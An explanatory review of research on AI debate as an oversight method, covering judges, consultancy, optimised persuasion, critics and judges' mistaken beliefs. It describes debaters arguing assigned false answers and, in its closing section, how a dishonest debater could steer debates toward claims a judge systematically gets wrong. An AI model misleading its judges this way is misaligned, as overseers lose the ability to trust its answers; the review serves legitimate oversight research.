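GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the text. The model would have done better by reading the story and answering directly than by judging a debate between two copies of itself. Debate would be worth using only where the developer could not trust the model's direct answer.

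Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. Their confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, though. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% sure in about two thirds of cases, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### How the quotations worked

A debater put each quotation between markers. A program then searched the story for those exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled the quotation verified if it found them or unverified if it did not. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

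The check confirms that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. A debater could quote a character's lie as if it were a fact, and the opponent would have to point this out by quoting another passage. Khan and colleagues note that without the check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

They also tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, in debate and in consultancy. It was lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. So adding arguments to quotations mostly helped the side that was wrong. The main trials still included arguments because people find transcripts with them more natural to read.

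Two findings support the objection that the judge benefits from retrieved evidence and not from better reasoning. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, included some material from QuALITY and reported that most QuALITY questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations.

The opponent is still useful despite this objection, because even when two debaters exchange only quotations, each has a reason to find the passage the other would prefer to leave out. In consultancy, nobody has that reason. Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong human verdicts and found that 74% of those in consultancies involved evidence that the judge had failed to extract. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side had chosen poor quotations.

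The objection weakens the link to the 2018 theory, in which debaters narrow a huge argument down to one point. In QuALITY, the evidence is often already short enough to check, and the debaters only have to find it. A good result there is therefore little evidence that debate would help a judge with a proof or a long scientific argument.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters. They made them more persuasive with best-of-N, usually with N set to 16:

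1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, reads each version next to a fixed reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right.
3. It gives the probability that the debater's answer is correct.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

Since GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, this amounts to optimising directly for the judge's approval. No step uses the right answer.

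To measure the effect, they ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models using different amounts of this optimisation or a method that revised arguments after criticism. They gave each debater an overall rating, like a chess player's, and separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy depends on the gap between those two separate ratings, so it doesn't change if the debater improves equally at defending both kinds of answer. If the rating for right answers is 100 points higher, the expected accuracy is 64%, and if it is 200 points higher, the expected accuracy is 76%.

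Some debaters improved more than others, and those that won more often overall also had a larger advantage when defending the right answer. On a separate set of questions, debates between copies of the more successful debaters led to more accurate verdicts. The researchers describe this correlation between persuasiveness and judge accuracy as strong, and it also appeared with two other models as judges. In consultancy, by contrast, consultants that convinced the judge more often made the judge less accurate, because optimisation helped them more with wrong answers than with right ones.

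This is the strongest support for debate in the four studies. Models trained to be helpful and honest tend to lie badly, and they sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which could make debate look better than it is. But the same kinds of model became better liars under the same optimisation when they had no opponent, so poor lying alone is unlikely to explain why optimisation helped the judge in debates.

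The choice of underlying model affected the ratings more than the optimisation did. A stronger model may find better evidence for the truth for reasons unrelated to being rewarded for winning. The relation still held when the researchers looked only at best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, but it was weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments. Increasing N from 16 to 32 did not make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive.

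Developers could use such a relation because they can measure a win rate without knowing any answers. But debaters trained with reinforcement learning could learn ways to fool the judge that best-of-16 sampling would not reveal. Researchers trained debaters on QuALITY in 2023 and 2024 to study the effects of such training. In the trials described here, the researchers assigned the answers, so only judge accuracy could change.

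### Why the results changed

The studies differed in many ways, and nobody repeated the earlier ones with only one feature changed. Michael and colleagues suggested that longer debates, questions from the judge and a larger gap in knowledge explained the different results.

Debate length is a doubtful explanation. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found one-turn and two-turn debates equally good for the judge. Michael and colleagues argued that debaters lie less if the debate can always continue for another round. But the model debaters in 2024 knew that they had three rounds, and human judges still did well. Those judges also did just as well without asking questions.

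In the later studies, more skilled debaters helped judges more. Human debaters helped more than GPT-4 did in 2023, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 helped more than weaker models did in 2024. It is less clear that skill explains the difference between the early and later studies, because the writers in 2022 were selected professionals with a financial incentive to persuade, and their arguments seemed good to the researchers who rated them.

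A shortage of time does not explain the early results well either. In the first study's pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds led to nearly the same accuracy, and most judges in the main trial answered before their 90 seconds ran out. In the second study, judges had five minutes. Incentives are also a poor explanation. The 2022 judges earned money for right answers, while the 2024 judges received no feedback after their initial training and were still right 88% of the time.

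Access to the story is a better explanation. The judges in 2022 could search the text, and even with only 90 seconds and no help they were right about two thirds of the time, so they had less to gain from the debaters and more reason to ignore them. About a quarter of the judges who answered a survey in the first study said they mistrusted the arguments.

The comparisons also changed, which may matter just as much. All four studies gave judges quotations, but in 2022 the comparison group had the same quotations as the group that read the arguments, so the studies measured only what the arguments added. The 2023 and 2024 studies compared debate with a consultant who had a reason to hide half the evidence, or with no help at all. The 2024 debates would also have failed to beat quotations alone, at least with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

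The four results are therefore less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest. They are consistent with the idea that judges benefit when each side has a reason to show them evidence, and gain little from the prose around it. In later trials where the judge could see the whole question, debate usually still outperformed forced consultancy, but it outperformed a judge working alone much less consistently.

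## Debates in which a weaker model judges and sees the whole question, 2024 to 2026

A judge who sees the whole question but isn't capable enough to answer it needs help with the reasoning, not just quotations. This is closer to the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018. Researchers have studied it mainly with language models in every role, the judge being a weaker one.

### Nine sets of questions

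*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine collections. Each question had two possible answers. Three collections came with an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered college subjects, school mathematics, artificial logic puzzles, graduate-level science and questions designed to test truthfulness, and the sixth combined text with images.

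Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds. The judges were three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0) and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with forced consultancy on all the tasks. Outperforming a judge who answers the question alone is a harder test, and on the five text datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, whether debate did so depended on which model was judging.

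| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. This leaves the middle two judges, for whom the benefit was small or absent. A p-value of 0.037 is also not very strong evidence when it is the lowest of several comparisons.

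They suggested that some practice at judging might have improved the results, since developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge arguments. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help, and often made them less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues found that one round of debate worked as well as three. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made the debaters win more often but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They called this a mildly negative sign, since this kind of selection, known as best-of-N, is a stand-in for training. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden from the judge, as Khan and colleagues had found, but there was no clear trend on questions the judge could see in full.

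The judge's ability seems to matter more than the debaters'. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran a similar debate on the truthfulness questions with many combinations of models. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while making the debaters stronger had little effect. The researchers took this as good news for oversight because stronger debaters did not overwhelm the judge. However, they assumed that both debaters would argue in earnest.

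Debate may not help at all on much harder questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied cases from three collections of expert-level questions where two models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. When the models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and change sides, judges were right 62.1% of the time.

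This improvement depends on the models being sincere, which Jiang and colleagues assume. In their theory, the judge nearly always accepts an answer once both models agree on it. The higher accuracy may therefore come mostly from one model persuading the other, and it is weak evidence about whether the judge could catch a lie.

All of these were free-form debates, in which debaters write ordinary prose and no rule makes them narrow the dispute to a single step. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also study such debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

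### When the model picks its own answer

Because forced consultancy is a weak comparison, Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when the strong model defends the answer it gives when asked directly. They used existing sessions, selecting the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's direct answer. In each debate, they followed the debater whose answer matched. These matching answers were right 88% of the time on questions with hidden articles, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on questions with images.

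In consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Because most of the answers were right, overall judge accuracy was no higher in debate than in consultancy, and it was lower for the weaker judges.

Debate could still be the better source of reward, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so 74 verdicts are correct. In debate, the judge accepts 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so 72 verdicts are correct. The judge is two points more accurate in consultancy, but consultancy rewards wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

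In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to using judge accuracy to evaluate any oversight method. They imagine a scheme, OpenTrust, in which the strong model answers and the judge always believes it. In a quick experiment with school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have a judge accuracy above 90% while providing no oversight.

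They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Let p(true) be the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The measure doesn't depend on how often today's models are honest, which is useful because that rate might be different for a future model.

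Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and several stronger models arguing, some of which could use a calculator. The researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values. This version equals 2(p(true) − p(false)), so halving their results gives the difference in probability.

| Format | Average p(true) − p(false) |
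|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.14 to 0.18 |

For the judge alone, the difference is the probability it assigns to the right answer minus the probability it assigns to the wrong one. Debate increased this difference by six to nine points. Consultancy was far worse than giving the judge no help, so a method could beat consultancy on these problems without helping the judge.

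Sudhir and colleagues suspect that asking the consultant questions made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions from the models that gave a single argument, which could account for some of the gap. Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and it only measures what happens when models act honest or dishonest on request.

### A critic that may agree

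Debate had a clearer success in May 2026. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The judge saw the full problem and answer.

The proposer wrote its own solution. A critic, played by the same model, read the solution and said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker model from the same family accepted or rejected the solution. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Unlike in most earlier work, no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

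One set of tasks was 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests. The other was 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and produces the correct grid for a new case. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%.

Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could have scored well by accepting everything. The researchers therefore reported macro-F1. An F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one kind of answer. For wrong answers, it is

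2 × wrong answers rejected ÷ (2 × wrong answers rejected + right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted).

The F1 score for right answers is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. In this invented example, 60 of 100 answers are right.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
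| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |
| No critic | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 70% | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| With critic | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 82% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The critic in the last row halves the number of wrong answers accepted, which raises accuracy by 12 points and macro-F1 by 16. Macro-F1 can therefore rise by more than the share of correct verdicts.

The May experiments covered five pairs of models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added three trials with competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June. The middle columns of the table give macro-F1. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution without speeches, and "one critique" means it also saw the critic's opening but no rebuttals. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from consultancy to full debate.

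| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
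| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 and beat the judge reading the answer alone by at least 15. The second result is stronger evidence for debate than most earlier trials provided when nothing was hidden from the judge. On the other two code pairs, debate made no significant difference.

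Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The critic could name an input on which a program would fail, or an example grid that did not fit the proposed rule, and the judge could check it. The paper reports that wrong answers accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points across the three successful pairs. The accuracy figures published in June suggest that this is a share of all answers. As a share of wrong answers alone, the drop was roughly 23 to 28 points. The judges accepted about as many right answers as before.

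The first critique produced nearly all of the effect. On the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The researchers concluded that anyone who only needs a verdict can skip the rebuttals, but they did not test whether rebuttals are useful during training.

The extra computing power does not explain the gain on code. When a second consultant solved the problem and defended its own answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did not significantly improve, and the smaller Qwen judge got worse.

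### Why only some pairs improved

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone. This gap is easy to confuse with the gap between how well the strong model checks solutions and how well it produces them. The strong model was better at checking in all five pairs, including the unsuccessful ones, with success rates of 60% to 74% at solving and 76% to 91% at checking. But in the unsuccessful pairs the critic had little or no advantage over the judge, with a macro-F1 slightly lower than the judge's for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair.

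An experiment with a stronger judge fits this explanation. The researchers kept the same transcripts but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that had played the critic. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better on its own. After a debate, it performed almost the same as the old judge.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claim rather than just repeat it. To measure this, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%.

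The evidence for this condition is weaker. Both conditions failed on the same two pairs, so these trials cannot separate their effects. The June post also reports that, for the successful Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the critic making its mistakes on harder questions. Still, the researchers suspect that much of the judging consisted of accepting the critic's conclusion without really checking it, even though the judge had appeared to check nearly every answer, so written checks may not stop a judge from following the critic.

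If so, the judge's accuracy depends on the critic's honesty. These critics were free to agree with the proposer and earned nothing by misleading anyone. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, commented under *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this sounded less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader". The criticism seems fair, because a developer needs the judge only when it can't trust the critic's verdicts and use them directly. The trials show that a weak judge can make use of a good critic, but they don't show whether it can resist one that tries to mislead it.

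### How much the numbers can support

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so their success could be due to general ability rather than the gap between critic and judge. The puzzle set was small, and the 95% confidence interval for debate's lead with the Opus pair runs from 6 to 26 points. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots. People might respond differently from model judges, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

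The results depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to make its own check. Removing these instructions improved the Qwen judge's results in consultancy and cut debate's lead on code from 14 points to 7.3. The researchers consider the lower figure the safer estimate. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

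Another objection was to the metric, F1. Michael pointed out that it favours a judge who accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if the verdicts are random. Judges accept nearly everything in consultancy, so debate might look better only because it makes them reject more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the successful Qwen pair on code. If the judge had accepted as many answers in each format as it actually did, but picked them at random, debate's macro-F1 would have been 0.498 and consultancy's 0.487, a difference far too small to explain the result.

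The accuracy figures mostly support their reply, but the gain on mathematics is less impressive by this measure. There, the same Qwen pair scored 15.5 points higher on macro-F1 with debate than with consultancy, but only 2.5 points higher on accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues count the mathematics trials with the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairs as further successes, making five out of eight. The gpt-oss result is doubtful because its judge scored 0.682 in consultancy and 0.746 in debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant had lowered the judge's score, and the critic only brought it back to about where it started. For the smaller Qwen judge, a full debate was worse than no debate. Only the larger Qwen pair clearly gained from a critic in mathematics, and it did slightly better with one critique than with a full debate.

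The May paper had given a reason to be careful with mathematics. In a trial run, a critic accepted without verifying its main step an inequality proof that reached the right number. A grader who compares only final answers would count that as a success for the critic. In another problem, the critic endorsed a short argument for a wrong answer after confirming the arithmetic.

### A check before using debate on new questions

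Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge on the kind of question a developer plans to use debate for. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 200 questions about errors in chemistry reports, and experts have established the right answers. The proposer answers all of them and gets 120 right.

The judge first labels each answer alone. The critic then labels the same answers and gives its reasons, and the judge labels them again after reading the critique.

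| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 108 of 120 | 48 of 80 | 140 of 200 |
| Critic | 108 of 120 | 20 of 80 | 168 of 200 |
| Judge with critique | 106 of 120 | 26 of 80 | 160 of 200 |

The critic is better than the judge, and the judge uses its criticism. The judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and this gap rises from 30 percentage points to about 56. The gap determines how strongly the verdicts reward being right.

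The developer should next separate the answers by whether the critic was right.

| | Judge correct alone | Judge correct with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Critic right (168 answers) | 124 | 152 |
| Critic wrong (32 answers) | 16 | 8 |

The critique corrected 28 of the judge's verdicts and made eight correct ones wrong. The judge kept only half of its correct verdicts when the critic contradicted them, so it mostly followed the critic. This improved its accuracy because the critic was usually right. If the critic had been right about only 140 answers, the same number as the judge alone, and the judge had followed it as often, the judge would have reached about 142 correct verdicts.

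The number of questions also matters, because with 40 questions and the same rates, the critique would correct about six wrong verdicts and make two correct ones wrong, which could easily happen by chance. Repeating the check with a second judge prompt would also be sensible, since the prompt changed the Qwen results so much.

A faulty answer key can make measurements of a judge's accuracy unreliable. In an earlier trial by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a popular set of coding tasks, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% in debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced this to tests that rejected some programs that followed the instructions, so the judge was marked wrong for accepting good code. In their review of all 1,140 tasks, an automated first pass found problems in 57%.

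So far the critic has tried to be right, but in training it might get more reward by misleading the judge. The developer should therefore also have it write the most convincing objection it can to each of the 108 right answers the judge accepted when judging alone. If the judge still accepts 95 of them, it is probably checking the objections. If it accepts only 40, a critic could win most debates by attacking every answer, and the proposer would lose much of its reward for being right.

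## People as judges when they start with mistaken beliefs, 2025 and 2026

In the trials with hidden stories, human judges had little reason to prefer either answer before they read the debate, and Khan and colleagues found them more accurate than model judges in every format. But people who rate answers about medicine or the climate often already have an opinion, which may be wrong. Irving and Askell expected debate to help judges who drop a mistaken belief once somebody points it out, and to mislead judges who welcome any argument for it. Two studies grouped people by their existing beliefs to see how they would respond to debate.

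### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which many people hold strong views. The judges had help from either a debate or a consultancy.

Debate improved judges' accuracy by 4% to 10% over consultancy. It also improved their calibration, so their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Accuracy rose by up to 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but only by 4.7% among sceptical judges who had misjudged claims at first.

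The smaller figure matters most for mistaken beliefs. Debate moved the sceptics towards the truth, so it did not simply reinforce their bias, but their gain was less than a third of the largest gain among mainstream judges. Some of that larger gain may have come from correcting details without challenging people's broader beliefs. For example, someone who trusts vaccines can be wrong about how long their protection lasts and accept a correction easily.

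Rahman and colleagues also ran the trial with model judges. Models told to adopt human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. The researchers saw this as promising for the supervision of advanced AI. The result also suggests that the personas are less suitable as stand-ins for people, because they were right more often and so did not reproduce people's mistakes.

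### Ten little-known developments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments about which people's opinions were likely to be weaker, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each, they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific statements.

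One false general statement was that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies at or above the speed of sound. Two more specific statements on the same topic concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. People who believed a false general statement tended to believe the related false specific statement too. The two beliefs matched about 67% of the time.

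Each participant judged only one debate:

1. The participant chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they held the mistaken belief.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate of three rounds about the specific statements, or questioned a consultant who defended one of them.
4. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

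Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with at most 100 words per turn. Each debater had to stay consistent with the general statement that fitted its side, which stopped the dishonest one from quietly switching to a true claim. In the debate on aircraft, the honest debater pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges had no source text with verified quotations and were told not to look anything up, so anyone who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

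The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They excluded the others mainly because the person failed an attention check or rushed. The best-known result comes from 92 of those 507.

| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
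| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). Accuracy after consultancy did not rise.

### How good is 57.6%?

With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The improvement was significant, but it started from unusually low accuracy. In the other four conditions, people were right between 50% and 52% of the time before the debate or consultancy.

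A group that starts with more wrong answers than right ones tends to improve even if people change their minds at random. In this group, 23 people switched, 19 to the right answer and four away from it. If they had switched at random, about 13.5 would have moved to the right answer and 9.5 away from it. Random switching could therefore explain about four of the net gain of 15 right answers, but probably not the rest.

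Two of the group experiments allow a better estimate, because participants read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion. Adding them gives a sample of 324 people, who were right 48% of the time before the debate and 59% afterwards (interval roughly 53% to 64%). Debate therefore probably left people slightly more accurate than guessing. The hidden-text judges of 2024 were right 88% of the time, but they had verified quotations to rely on and no earlier belief to give up.

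Carro and colleagues emphasise that debate corrects mistaken judgments. Counting the people who changed their answers suggests a somewhat different benefit.

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate, main experiment | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, all three experiments | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

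People corrected wrong answers at least as often with consultancy as with debate, but they were also persuaded to abandon right answers almost three times as often as in the pooled debates. The opponent therefore seems to have mainly protected people who were already right, much as it protected the frozen judge in the image experiments. That protection is still valuable because a developer does not know which answers need it.

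Judges' confidence also changed differently in the two formats. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, it rose from 58 to 68 and gave some indication of whether a verdict was right. In a pool of judges who were right 61.3% of the time overall, those with confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 improved accuracy by only one more point and left 28% of the verdicts. A developer could discard the unsure verdicts, but would have to run several debates to get one confident judgment.

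### People who held the false belief

Among the 45 people in the main debate condition who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose by 24 points, much more than among the others. This result was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .163), but that seems to reflect a cautious correction and a small sample rather than the absence of an effect. Thirteen of these people switched to the right answer and two switched away from it, and an exact test on those counts alone gives a p-value of about .007.

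The two group experiments had results in the same direction. Of the 143 people with a false general belief across the three experiments, 28% gave the right specific answer before the debate and 44% afterwards. Debate can therefore correct a judge who starts out wrong, but only about a third of those who had been wrong changed their minds, and people with the false belief still did no better than guessing.

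These results look better than the 4.7% that Rahman and colleagues found among sceptics. The topics may explain much of the difference. Few people hold strong views on exascale computing, and participants in Carro and colleagues' debates began with an average confidence of only 58 out of 100. In that study, less confident judges gained about four points more, but the difference was not significant. Nobody has yet run the same debate on weakly and strongly held beliefs, so the comparison between the two studies is only suggestive.

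### Whether the correction carries over to related questions

A judge who learns that Concorde flew passengers should do better on other questions about supersonic aircraft. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

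Accuracy was 50.56% on the question before the debate and 58.43% on the new question afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the test against guessing gave p = 1.0, the maximum, after correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, p would be about .14, which is still weak evidence.

The argument for transfer is that people did about as well on the new question as others did on the question they had seen debated, with a difference of only 0.8 points. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the result is also consistent with a complete failure to transfer. The study also had no group that answered the new question without reading a debate, so the new questions may just have been a little easier.

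Even if the effect is real, it is partly due to the rules, which required each debater to defend a general statement as well as a specific one. Every debate about American policy therefore also covered whether supersonic aircraft exist. The benefits of ordinary debates, which lack this requirement, might spread less widely.

### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several language models. The table shows how accurate six of them were when given no instruction about what to believe.

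| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the sharp decline of Gemma, the smallest of the six models, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy.

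The paper's title contrasts people, who improved, with weaker models, which did not. However, the five larger models could already answer most of the questions from their training, so they had little room to improve. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges. The result gives developers no reason to prefer human verdicts on these questions, but it suggests that a debate can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which would also be a problem on harder questions.

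The researchers also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Among judges given the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to its error may only have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective. These trials are therefore a poor substitute for tests on people who really hold the belief.

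### Errors that all point one way

If judges tend to err in a predictable direction, training on their verdicts can reward false answers. In Carro's experiments, about half the judges held the false general belief, because the researchers had balanced the groups. Of those judges, 44% ended up right, compared with 70% of the others. At those rates, a dishonest debater would win most verdicts if more than about 77% of raters held the false belief, and training would then reward the false answer. Many popular misconceptions may be that common, and a developer collecting ratings on a question without a known answer could not balance the raters in this way.

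Geoffrey Irving described the general problem in an August 2025 post for The Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment and control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the same problem "systematic human error" in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*. Among the causes, it lists people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, any of which can enter the training signal. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues go further and argue that alignment is largely a human problem, which the cognitive and social sciences should help to solve.

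Debate makes such errors more dangerous because the debaters help choose which claim the judge decides. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of claims and always wrong about the other 5%. If a dishonest debater can choose between two lines of argument at each of five moves, it can steer the debate to any of 32 final claims. If each of these has an independent 5% chance of being a claim the judge gets wrong, there is an 81% chance that at least one is. A dishonest debater who knew which claims the judge gets wrong could therefore win most debates. Asking the same judge again would not help, because the judge would make the same error each time.

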